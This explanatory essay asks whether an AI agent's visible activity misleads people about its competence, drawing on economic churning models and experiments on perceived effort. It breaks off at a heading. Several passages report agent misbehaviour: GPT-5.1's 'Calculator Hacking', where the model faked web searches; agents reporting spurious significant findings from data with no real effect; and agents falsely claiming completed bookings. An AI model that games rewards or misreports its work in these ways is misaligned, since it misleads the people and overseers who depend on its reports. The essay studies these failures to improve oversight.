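# Activity Volume as a Misleading Signal of AI Agent Competence

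## What a person sees of an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, choosing each one itself. Companies and researchers use agents to write software, analyse data, trade, search the web and fill in forms. An agent can work for hours and produce more code, log entries and prose than the person who assigned the task has time to read, but that person still has to decide whether to accept the result.

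*Activity volume* is how much an agent visibly does or produces, regardless of quality. People measure it in words, steps, trades, code changes or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). An agent that opens 40 files and writes a 3,000-word report has a higher activity volume than one that opens four files and writes 200 words, even if both reach the same wrong answer. People may take high volume as a sign of competence, trust the agent more than its results warrant, and check it less.

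### How an agent works

On its own, a language model only produces text. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains how that text turns into action. The model writes a *tool call*, which gives the name of an action and its details in a fixed format, for example a command to run on a computer. An ordinary program called the *harness* executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or its final reply. The harness keeps this loop going, and a *run* is the whole process from the first instruction to the final reply. The *trace* is the record of the run that a person can look at: the agent's steps, its tool calls and the reasons it gave. Some writers call it a log, a transcript or a trajectory.

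*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the expense. If the employer's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. Nobody wrote these steps down in advance, and a second run of the same request might take more or fewer, partly because a model picks its words at random from the likely ones.

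Agents can also hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel, so the number of agents on a task is another measure of activity volume, though not a very informative one. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects definitions of "agent", quotes Boris Mann's May 2026 remark that "11 AI agents" is a meaningless phrase, about as informative as 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs.

### One task from request to report

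Gunsilius and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to know how a minimum wage increase affected employment. The researcher puts the data files in a folder, starts a coding agent, states the question and outlines a method. The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on one estimate to report. For example, it might analyze both teenagers and adults, then report the estimate for teenagers because their employment seems to have responded more.

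What the researcher sees during the run depends on the product, but the first view usually shows little. GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, labels each task given to an agent "queued", "working", "waiting for review" or "completed" (GitHub, 2026). One more click shows the agent's progress, token usage, session length and a log of its reasoning and tools, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, collapses some calls to outside services into a single line such as "Called slack 3 times", which the user can expand with a key listed in Anthropic's *Interactive mode*.

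Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended this kind of condensing in early 2026 on the forum Hacker News, where Cherny posts as bcherny. When the product came out, Cherny wrote, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before it went off track. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained that the output overwhelmed them. Several users disliked the condensed version. One asked what anybody was supposed to do with the knowledge that the agent had "read 2 files". Another, a chief technology officer, wanted the file names in the first few seconds, because they show whether the agent has started in the wrong place. Files that mention "payment", for example, can belong to quite different parts of a business. Cherny replied that the short lines give users some understanding of what the model is doing, and pointed to a setting that brings the file names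 back. The users had a point, because a count of files measures only activity volume. Showing everything is not an easy solution either, since people find long lists of steps hard to check.

At the end of the run, the agent hands over its code and its conclusions. If the researcher's team keeps its code on GitHub, the agent submits its script as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge code changes into a project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a reviewer who opens one sees a description with comments, the history of the changes, the results of automated checks, and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files. The agent also writes a *work report*, its own account of what it did and found. Here that might be a page on methods and a statement that the increase reduced teenage employment, with a note that the result is statistically significant (chance alone would produce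 one like it less than one time in twenty).

An agent's report covers the analysis it settled on, and the reader may never learn how many others it tried. If a policy had no effect, 20 independent tests of it would still produce at least one "significant" result about 64% of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding, and the agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time. Each additional analysis is another chance of a fluke, so in this kind of work more activity can make the reported result less reliable.

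Other choices appear in the trace, but nobody points them out. An agent that drops incomplete records has changed which population the study describes, and one that changes an evaluation criterion may have changed the conclusion. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples and notes that the evidence for such a choice is spread across messages, tool results and intermediate files. The user would want to know about the choice even if it is reasonable.

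Even a patient reader cannot learn everything from the trace. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that a trace lists the programs the agent started but does not show what those programs did on the machine. Some model providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form. In another post, bcherny wrote that Claude Code hides the reasoning from the screen because most people do not look at it, though users can turn summaries back on. Anthropic concedes that once subagents share the work, the user no longer has a single thread of actions to follow.

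The most important thing outside the trace is the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight booking. The agent may write, sometimes wrongly, that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a coding agent lists the numbers of turns, tool calls and tokens as metrics, separ
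from the checks that decide whether the agent succeeded. A traveller can look up a reservation in a minute, but the minimum wage researcher has no such database and would have to redo much of the work to find out whether the estimate is right.

### Principals, overseers and trust

The *principal* is the person or organization an agent acts for, such as the employee who wants the travel money back. The *overseer* is the person who checks the agent's work and can reject or correct it, such as an accountant who can return the claim. Often one person is both. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents ask their users for approval as they go, which makes every user an overseer, whether or not they have the time or expertise.

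*Calibrated trust* is confidence that matches how often the agent is right. An accountant with calibrated trust expects four claims in five to be correct when four in five are. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the agent's right results from its wrong ones, so that the accountant returns the claims with wrong amounts and passes the others. A person can have calibrated trust without discrimination. If 80 of 100 claims are correct, an accountant who gives each claim an 80% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which 20 are wrong. If longer reports then raise the accountant's confidence in all 100 claims alike, more of the wrong claims get through along with the right ones. Researchers who study how people use automated advice want something closer to discrimination. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*,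 describe "appropriate reliance" as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

Two habits interfere with a person's review of an agent's work. *Automation bias* is accepting an automated system's output, even when it is wrong, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, the accountant approves a hotel charge because the agent entered it, without opening the receipt. *Habituation* is paying less attention to items after seeing many similar ones. The accountant reads the first ten approval requests of the morning but approves the fiftieth without reading it. Anthropic says that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts when a task needs dozens of actions, and Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for much the same thing. Habituation is more directly tied to volume because it develops over many claims, while automation bias can occur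 on the first.

### Three claims about volume

People who worry about activity volume tend to make three claims together: that volume raises trust, that it is a poor guide to competence, and that it weakens checking. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

A manager might have two agents that file expense claims, one taking 60 steps per claim and the other ten. The busier agent uses its extra steps to compare each entry with the receipt and gets 95% of claims right, against 70% for the other. The manager trusts the busier agent more but still opens every receipt from both. Volume has raised the manager's trust, but in this case it is a good guide to competence and has not led the manager to check less.

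If both agents instead got 80% right, and the manager ignored the step counts, trusted the two equally and opened every receipt, volume would be a poor guide to competence but would do no harm, because nobody would be using it.

A long log can weaken checking without changing how much the manager trusts the agent. Suppose the agents are again at 95% and 70%, and the manager, who has never compared their results, considers them equally reliable. The manager has one hour for each agent and reads the log before opening the receipts. The busy agent's log takes up most of its hour, so half its receipts stay unopened.

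Activity volume does damage when it raises the manager's trust but has little to do with competence, because the manager will then rely on the wrong agent about as often as the right one. If the manager also checks the busy agent less, they will miss the errors that would have corrected their impression. Checking an agent less makes sense if it really does make fewer mistakes, so a drop in checking is evidence that volume misleads only when errors have not dropped too.

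### Why people look at volume at all

Judging human workers by how much they produced had some basis. A long and careful report took its author days. A manager could quickly count pages, sales calls or finished forms, but might need a year to learn whether the report's advice was any good. People who could not do the job also usually struggled to produce large amounts of work that resembled it. Economists call a costly act that reveals ability a signal. Writing has long served as one. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a paper on how people judge others by their messages, mentions the cover letters that help employers choose whom to interview and the publications in which academics show their intellect and effort.

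Language models have made that signal easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, built a statistical model of hiring from Freelancer.com data and simulated a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models.

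Readers can adapt, at least in part. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that when a large online labor platform gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. But *Blissful (A)Ignorance* finds that people still form overly positive impressions from written messages, even though AI writing is widespread. Both studies concern people who write with AI, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

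Output is an even weaker sign of effort when an agent produces it. An agent can write an extra page with no effort, while the principal pays a little more for tokens and the overseer has more to read. Anthropic says that the number of code changes it merges per day grew more than tenfold, until the system that stores the code became its biggest development bottleneck. That figure measures how much software now arrives for review, but not how good it is. High volume can still reflect useful work, since a competent agent may well run more tests than a careless one, and those tests show up as tool calls. People have to measure whether volume tracks competence in practice.

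### What different kinds of evidence can show

An economic model can show when an agent would gain by looking busy, given assumptions about what the principal can observe, but not how often those assumptions hold. A controlled experiment can test whether the length of an answer or the number of visible steps affects people's trust, by varying these while keeping correctness fixed. The usual weakness of such experiments is that participants spend only a short session on tasks where little depends on the answer.

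Comparisons by human and machine raters are much more numerous, and researchers can use them to measure a preference for longer output very precisely. But a rater who prefers the longer of two answers has not necessarily relied on it for anything. Records of reviewers at work cover decisions with real consequences, but it is difficult to isolate the effect of volume in them because people may give the busiest agents the hardest jobs, and the records may not show which of the accepted changes were bad.

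Audits compare an agent's report of its work with its trace or with the outcome. They can show how far such reports can be trusted, but finding out whether readers believed them takes a separate study. Tests of new report formats come closest to measuring what a principal would want to know, provided the experimenters record whether overseers caught more errors as well as whether they felt more confident in their decisions.

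## Economic models of why an agent keeps busy

Economists modelled needless activity decades before AI agents existed, mostly among fund managers. In economics, an *agent* is anyone who acts on a principal's behalf, so the fund manager is the agent and the client is the principal. The client wants a manager who can spot mispriced stocks, but can only infer that ability from the manager's trades and returns. Economists call it *churning* when a manager trades without useful information in order to look informed.

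### Trading to look informed

Trueman (1988), in *A theory of noise trading in securities markets*, gives an early model in which a fund manager's pay depends on the fund's return and on how able the client believes the manager to be. Informed managers trade to profit from what they know, so a manager who never trades looks uninformed, and some uninformed managers therefore trade too. Scotti (2009), in *Asset Delegation, Career Concerns and Trade Volume*, finds that uninformed managers are more likely to trade when the asset is volatile. Trueman assumes that a better reputation brings higher pay, which leaves open why a sensible client would not pay managers to refrain from trading when they have no useful information.

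*Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare* (Dow and Gorton, 1997) explains why a portfolio manager can have a reason to look busy. A manager who searches for a profitable trade sometimes finds none, and the best decision is then to leave the portfolio alone. But the client sees only that nothing happened, and can't tell whether the manager was "actively doing nothing", having searched and found no good trade, or "simply doing nothing".

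A fee for not trading would let people with no talent take the job and collect the fee, and would let talented managers stop searching, as Dow and Gorton point out. So the client has to pay for good results instead. The client can penalize bad results only to a limited extent, because limited liability caps what the manager can lose. A manager with no good trade to make then gets nothing for waiting. A random trade might turn out well, and if it doesn't, the client bears most of the loss. Some managers therefore trade even though they have no reason to prefer one stock to another.

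Everyone in this model acts rationally. The client knows that some of the trades are gambles but cannot write a better contract. Scotti notes that good managers in the model sometimes churn too, so a gamble isn't always a sign of a bad manager.

Dow and Gorton also show that pointless trading can leave everyone better off. The trading itself lowers clients' returns. But the market also contains hedgers, who trade to protect themselves against a risk, such as an oil worker who sells oil shares. When managed funds earn less, hedgers earn more, so hedging becomes cheaper and they do more of it. This makes the market busier, which lets an informed manager invest a larger sum. The manager earns a lower percentage return, but the total profit is higher if the sum has grown enough.

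That result depends on a market, where one trader's loss is another's gain. An AI agent that runs 40 pointless searches seems to benefit no one except the company that sells the tokens. But the difficulty of telling the two kinds of inactivity apart also applies to AI agents. An agent that looks for security flaws in a program and reports none may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all, and the principal cannot tell which unless the agent records what it examined and why it did not act.

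### Trading at an expected loss

*Financial equilibrium with career concerns* (Dasgupta and Prat, 2006) includes the client's decision to keep or replace the manager in its model. The client hires a manager at random for the first of two periods, sees the return, and then either keeps that manager or picks another at random for the second. Each period has one asset, which is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing. A good manager knows which it will be, while a bad manager has no information about it. Either type can buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing.

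The dealers on the other side know that some orders come from people who know the answer, so they charge buyers more than 50 cents and pay sellers less. A manager who trades without information therefore loses money on average. If the client's decision did not depend on the manager's behavior, bad managers would stay out of the market.

When the client's decision to keep a manager depends on the manager's first-period record, Dasgupta and Prat find an equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing only their own behavior) in which every manager trades in that period. Good managers trade in the right direction, and bad ones buy or sell at random. The client keeps a manager who traded correctly and replaces one who traded wrongly or not at all.

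A numerical example shows why a bad manager would trade at random rather than sit still. Suppose 30% of managers are good and that, on average, one other order per period comes from people who trade for unrelated reasons. By Dasgupta and Prat's formula, dealers then charge 57.5 cents for an asset worth 50 cents on average, so a random purchase loses 7.5 cents on average. Suppose the manager receives a flat fee of 5 cents per period plus 10% of any gain, and bears 10% of any loss. The random trade costs the manager 0.75 cents on average, but it has a 50% chance of being right and earning a second 5-cent fee, which is worth 2.5 cents. At these prices, the manager would have to bear more than a third of the loss before sitting still became the better choice.

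Every manager in this model trades, so the client does not treat a trade as evidence of skill. A correct trade raises the client's estimate of the probability that the manager is good, but only from 30% to 46%, because half of the churners also guess right. (In general, if a share γ of managers is good, the probability after one correct trade is 2γ/(1 + γ).) A manager who does not trade, however, has no chance of being kept.

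The client could stop the churning by paying managers one and a half times the normal fee for a period without trades, to make up for the lost chance of being rehired. When good managers are rare, though, most of this money would go to bad ones, and the client may do better to tolerate the churning. The client also has less reason to stop it because some of the cost falls on others, such as the next client, who cannot tell a lucky manager from a good one. Dasgupta and Prat derived these results for contracts that cover one period at a time, and found no clear result for longer ones.

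Their managers can trade only one unit, so the model explains why a bad manager trades but not how much. Scotti lets managers choose the size of their orders. Informed managers place larger orders when the asset's value is further from average. Uninformed managers copy them, so they trade larger quantities as the asset gets riskier.

### What a single action reveals

How much a principal should learn from activity depends on how often unskilled agents are active. Suppose that 30% of agents are skilled, and that a skilled agent finds a real opportunity on 40% of days and acts only on those days. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent is skilled once the principal has seen it act. If unskilled agents act on a share *u* of days, that probability is

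(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × *u*).

The top of the fraction is the share of all agents that are skilled and act on a given day, and the bottom is the share of all agents that act. For an idle day, the principal replaces 0.4 with 0.6 and *u* with 1 − *u*.

| Unskilled agents act on | Probability of skill after an action | Probability of skill after an idle day |
|---|---|---|
| no days | 100% | 20% |
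| 40% of days | 30% | 30% |
| 80% of days | 18% | 56% |

If unskilled agents never act, one action proves that an agent is skilled. If they act as often as skilled agents do, the principal's estimate of the chance that the agent is skilled stays at 30%, whatever the agent does. If they act on 80% of days, an action lowers that estimate and an idle day raises it.

Now suppose a principal believes that unskilled agents never act, when in fact they act on 80% of days. Out of 1,000 agents, 120 skilled and 560 unskilled ones act on a given day, and the principal is certain that all 680 are skilled. Keeping those 680 and dropping the rest loses 180 of the 300 skilled agents, and only 18% of the remaining agents are skilled. Choosing at random would have kept the share at 30%.

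Watching for longer makes this worse. Over ten days an unskilled agent acts about eight times and a skilled one about four, so a principal who prefers the busiest agents will mostly pick unskilled ones. The same counts would be very useful to a principal who knew the true rates. If the days are independent, an agent that acted on four days out of ten has a 95% chance of being skilled, and one that acted on eight has less than a 2% chance.

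Unskilled agents may act often, even when this reveals their lack of skill, because the principal hasn't noticed and still rewards them for it, or because they don't know they are unskilled. Dasgupta and Prat show that churning arises in their model if good managers are more likely than bad ones to receive some information, however flawed, because doing nothing then suggests that a manager is bad. They also describe a case in which having information to trade on is evidence of low quality, because bad managers always receive information, though it is right only half the time, while good managers receive very precise information two-thirds of the time and none otherwise.

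Some AI agents may be closer to this case than to deliberate churning. A weak agent that can always produce a plausible finding will report more findings than a better one that recognizes when it has nothing to report. But if principals began to favor quiet agents, low activity would soon stop being a reliable sign of skill, because developers could make unskilled agents quiet too and would have a reason to do so.

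### When activity does show ability

An action is evidence of skill only if skilled agents take it more often than unskilled ones. That tends to happen when the action takes unskilled agents more effort and the reward justifies the effort only for skilled ones. Suppose a detailed technical report takes an expert five days and a novice 60, and the author of a good-looking one gets a contract worth 30 days of work. The expert writes the report and the novice doesn't, so the client can safely hire whoever sends one.

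Then a writing tool cuts both times to a tenth, so the expert needs half a day and the novice needs six days. The novice still takes twelve times as long, but six days of work is worthwhile for a contract worth 30 days, so both send reports. Reports distinguish experts from novices only while the effort of writing one deters novices, and a general fall in that effort can remove the deterrent even if experts keep the same relative advantage.

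In job applications, the link between effort and tailoring may even have reversed. Galdin and Silbert measured how much time freelancers spent on a proposal and how closely it was tailored to the job. Before language models, proposals that took more time tended to be better tailored. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more time tended to be less tailored, although average tailoring was higher than before at every level of effort. An employer who still took a well-tailored proposal as a sign of hard work would then have been misled.

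*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the market for academic research assistants. A professor sees an assistant's routine and non-routine work and decides whether to give a good recommendation. AI lets a weak assistant produce routine work that looks like a strong one's, which the paper calls "effort laundering". For a good recommendation to remain a credible sign of ability, the professor has to ignore routine output altogether, which is demanding because most output is usually routine.

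*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the distinction between costly signals and *cheap talk*, messages that take no effort or money to send, to AI systems. It argues that an AI system can dilute any costly signal with an appearance of competence. The principal then has to do the checking. The claim seems too sweeping to hold for *all* costly signals. Passing tests written by somebody else is harder for a worse coding agent, though passing 200 tests that the agent wrote itself may show very little.

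There is also evidence that activity can be informative among real fund managers. *How some active managers successfully time their trading* (Chicago Booth Review, 2015) describes research by Lubos Pastor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor, who found that active fund managers tended to earn higher returns in the year after they had traded more. Trading more is generally a bad idea for individual investors because of the costs, but the researchers followed managers over time and concluded that they seem to know when to trade. This is a reason to think a manager's busy year reflects real opportunities, but a weaker reason to prefer a busy manager to a quiet one.

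### Rewarding what is easy to count

A principal may also create useless activity by paying for it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks. The employer sees imperfect measures of performance and pays a fixed amount plus a bonus tied to each measure. In the main version of the model, effort is equally burdensome to the worker whichever task it goes to, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

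Suppose an analyst can spend each hour either writing pages, which the employer counts, or checking figures, which the employer does not see. If the employer pays a bonus per page, the analyst gives up an hour's bonus for every hour spent checking, so the employer gets more pages and more errors. Holmstrom described the underlying problem in a talk reported by MIT Sloan, saying that "quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder." His earlier paper with Milgrom shows that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when a good objective measure of output is available and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. The paper suggests that this may be why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage.

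Companies that adopt AI have run into the same problem with their own employees. Salesforce Ben, a trade news site, relays reports that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard of the 250 colleagues who used the most tokens, with titles such as "Token Legend". Anyone can rise on such a leaderboard by giving an agent pointless tasks. The belief that heavy token use is a sign of real work is now called "tokenmaxxing", and *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (Axios, 2026) describes it as a Silicon Valley fixation.

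The business software company Salesforce offers a replacement, the "agentic work unit", which it presented to Axios as a measure of output and impact. But in *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, Salesforce counts a unit when an agent processes a prompt, completes a chain of reasoning or calls a tool, which still measures activity volume. Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026) also lists a decision made, a record updated and a workflow triggered as examples. An updated record is closer to a result than a token is, though the agent may have updated the wrong record.

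Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies less neatly to the AI agent itself because it depends on attention being scarce. An agent can often write a longer report and still run the checks, at least until it reaches a limit on tokens or time. Their remedy, a fixed wage, is also hard to apply. An employer can pay one and rely on people to do a reasonable day's work, but a developer who trains a model by rewarding good attempts has to score the attempts somehow. The closest equivalent is to leave length and step counts out of the score. Their suggestion to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another may transfer better. A principal could have one agent write and another check, but would still need a way to judge the checker.

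### From fund managers to AI agents

An AI agent has no career and, as far as anyone knows, expects no fee. But developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well as a model attempts many tasks. Companies then choose among the finished models and decide whether to renew their subscriptions. If the people or programs that judge the work at these stages go by how it looks, they will favor models that look busy, whether or not any model intends to impress.

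At least one model seems to have learned something close to churning. The forum user Jayjader quotes OpenAI on a behavior in GPT-5.1 that the company named "Calculator Hacking". A training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This behavior made up most of the model's deception after release. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, OpenAI had accidentally offered a bonus for tool calls. This is only one case, and the reward came from a training mistake rather than from a person impressed by the activity.

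OpenAI also reports that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen over the course of some of their reinforcement learning. A model that considers its grader could in principle learn to pad its work for that grader, but thinking about grading is very different from padding work. The agents that reported findings from Gunsilius and colleagues' empty data more closely resemble Dow and Gorton's managers.

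Other differences between fund managers and AI agents both strengthen and weaken the analogy. The manager in the numerical example bore a tenth of the losses, while an AI agent bears none, so it has even less reason to avoid idle activity. An agent's skill also varies from task to task. The 30% in the Bayes example may be more realistic as the share of *tasks* that a given agent does well, in which case a good record on one kind of work is weak evidence of skill at another.

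An AI agent, however, is far easier to test than a fund manager. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes signaling, where the agent supplies information about itself, from *screening*, where the principal seeks it out. A company can screen an agent by giving it 100 tasks with known answers before adopting it, and the many customers of the same model can pool their experience. Developers can also screen agents during training when they can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. The pressure to look busy should therefore be weakest for tasks with reliable tests and strongest for open-ended work such as research reports, where the judge has little evidence beyond the report itself.

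### Whether results correct the principal

Principals see results as well as activity, so they should be able to tell when an agent is merely busy. For some tasks, such as booking a flight, they can tell within minutes.

But good information about results is not enough to stop churning. The client in Dasgupta and Prat's model learns the fund's exact return at the end of each period, and bad managers churn because a lucky result will get them rehired. If churners kept guessing, successive correct trades would raise the probability that the manager is skilled from 30% to 46%, 63%, 77%, 87% and then 93%, so the client would need five in a row to be more than 90% sure. A single wrong trade would show that the manager is bad, but only because good managers in the model never make mistakes.

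Real agents make mistakes, so the principal learns more slowly whether an agent is skilled. Suppose skilled agents are right 60% of the time and unskilled ones 50%. Each correct result then multiplies the odds that the agent is skilled by 1.2, and each wrong one by 0.8. An agent with a typical skilled record would need about 150 results to raise the principal's confidence in its skill from 30% to 90%. At one result a week, that would take almost three years, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model. An AI agent that trades stocks produces a profit or loss every day, so its principal gets results more often. But market prices move for many reasons, and the difference in skill may be smaller than in this example.

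The principal may never learn some results, such as whether the minimum wage estimate was right. A principal who drops the quiet agents also sees no more results from them. The principal may eventually learn from the busy agents' failures that activity does not prove skill, but cannot learn from them how good the dropped agents were. That would require keeping some quiet agents at work and comparing them with the busy ones.

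## Experiments on visible effort and waiting time

Looking busy helps only if activity impresses people. Psychologists have tested whether it does by showing people the same poem, search result or chatbot answer and changing only how much effort seems to have gone into it. Any difference in ratings therefore cannot come from the product itself.

### The effort heuristic

The *effort heuristic* is the habit of judging something's quality by how much effort seems to have gone into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) ran three experiments on it in *The effort heuristic*. In one, everyone read the same poem, but the researchers told half of the readers that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and told the other half 18 hours. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and thought it was worth more money.

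In another experiment, people judged two paintings by the same artist. Half heard that the first painting had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer the painting they believed had taken longer, including those who considered themselves experts. In the last experiment, which used medieval arms and armor, effort swayed people more when an object's quality was hard to judge.

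In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (2023), Ziano, Yeung and colleagues repeated the poem and painting experiments online. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised attempt with new participants produced mixed results.

This may be because readers of the poem saw a single number with nothing to compare it to, while those who judged the paintings saw 4 hours next to 26. One replication isn't enough to establish that this is the reason, but if it is, effort should matter more to a manager who compares two agents' logs than to one who reads a single log.

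People do not always take effort as a good sign. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) reminded some participants of the idea that good art takes effort and others of the idea that it takes talent. What participants inferred from effort depended on which idea they had in mind and on whether they were asked about quality or talent first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, found that the effort heuristic reversed for everyday creative work. Across three experiments, undergraduates rated drawings from a creativity test lower when they believed the drawings had taken a lot of effort. Perhaps a person who struggles over a simple sketch seems less gifted. An agent that takes 60 steps to rename a file might likewise look incompetent rather than thorough.

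Effort can also earn goodwill without changing people's opinion of the product. Morales (2005), in *Giving Firms an "E" for Effort*, ran three laboratory experiments in which firms put extra effort into making or displaying their products. Consumers were willing to pay more and gave better overall evaluations even when the products were no better. According to Morales, they did so out of gratitude, and stopped when they inferred that the firm was trying to persuade them.

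### The labor illusion

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) used simulated travel and dating websites in five experiments on showing customers effort while they wait. The travel site displayed the airlines it was searching while it prepared its list of fares. People who watched such a display sometimes preferred the slower website to one that returned identical results immediately. Buell and Norton call this the *labor illusion*.

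Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, point to two further results from those experiments. People valued the service more when it showed its search, but the number of sites it actually searched made no difference. When Buell and Norton varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more with the display at every length, but tended to value it less as the wait grew.

Buell and Norton attribute the effect to reciprocity, with people valuing the service more because they felt it had worked on their behalf. This feeling is a reason to like a service, but not necessarily to believe its results. For example, a traveller can appreciate a search that looks thorough and still compare prices elsewhere.

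### Slower chatbot replies

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested delay alone, with only a pulsing cursor as a sign of work. They had 240 people in the United States complete short writing or advice tasks with a chatbot. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first word, then wrote at the same speed for everyone.

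People rated the chatbot's answers for thoughtfulness on a scale from 1 to 7, giving them 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers slightly more useful at 9 seconds than at 2. But they did not trust the slower chatbot more, and the delay did not detectably change how many prompts they sent or how often they copied its text. The answers were not identical because the chatbot generated each one afresh, but the delay could not improve them.

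Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 63 said it had little or no effect on how they used or judged the chatbot. Others suspected a poor connection or some other fault, mostly after the longest waits.

Tan and colleagues suggest that designers could adjust delays to suit the task. In *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*, the technology writer Elgan (2026) objects that this would trick users, and says the purpose is to make people trust the answer more. Deliberate delay would mislead people about what the chatbot is doing, but in this experiment it did not raise their trust. Elgan acknowledges the researchers' warning that people may trust slower systems too much.

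Other studies found that people judge machines less favorably when they respond slowly. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants wanted to use the system that replied fastest and rejected the slowest. Chen and colleagues also cite Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), who found that people consider an algorithm's predictions less accurate when it produces them slowly. People see the slowness as effort, but they don't take that effort as a sign of accuracy because they think prediction should be easy for an algorithm.

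Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model's provider was overloaded, its answers took longer for reasons that had little to do with their content. Chen and colleagues used these delays to estimate the effect of waiting from about 80,000 votes, and found no detectable benefit. Their estimate of how doubling the wait changes an answer's chance of winning ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. Doubling the wait also made visitors less likely to ask a second question, by about 1.3 percentage points from a baseline of 23%.

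These findings are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word, whereas an overloaded provider slows the whole answer. But even in the laboratory, people gave no more credit to answers delayed by 20 seconds than to those delayed by 9, so there is little reason to expect an agent that runs for an hour to impress people more than one that runs for a minute.

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

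On compar:IA, how an answer appeared mattered far more than how long it took. To save money, the site stored earlier answers. When a visitor typed a question that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to have the model write a new answer or replay a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them (*streaming*). The developers had meant to replay stored answers at a similar pace, but a bug made most of them appear in full within a fraction of a second.

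Replayed answers won only 22% of the votes that picked a winner between a replayed answer and a fresh one. To check whether the stored answers were simply worse, Chen and colleagues compared votes on 265 texts that visitors had judged both fresh and replayed. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters could also tick reasons for their choice, and when the same text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

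The penalty for replayed answers came partly from the contrast with a fresh answer being written on the other side of the screen. Judging by how often visitors gave an answer a thumbs-up, the penalty shrank by about half when both answers were replays. The questions were mostly short ones that many visitors typed identically, such as a request for the capital of France, so the size of the effect may not carry over to long and unusual tasks.

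Perceived effort may not explain the votes. An answer that appears all at once may look like less work, but it may also be harder to follow than one that appears at a readable pace. Chen and colleagues propose showing readers the same answer over the same length of time, either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst, and telling half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If readers are inferring effort from the pace, telling them this should weaken the effect of pace.

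The votes for "incorrect" come closest to a measure of trust, but the researchers did not check which answers really were incorrect. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that readers accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones when the text appears at once. They accept 64 answers, of which 8 are wrong. Streaming might make readers more lenient in general or help them notice which answers are good:

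| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown at once | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| Streamed, readers more lenient | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Streamed, readers better at spotting right answers | 64 | 8 | 72 |

The two kinds of streaming have almost the same totals, although only the lenient readers let more errors through. The experiments on effort and waiting measure something like the total, because they ask people to vote or to rate liking, value or quality. To find out whether visible effort hides errors, researchers would have to include answers with known mistakes and count how many of those answers people accept.

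### Visible "thinking"

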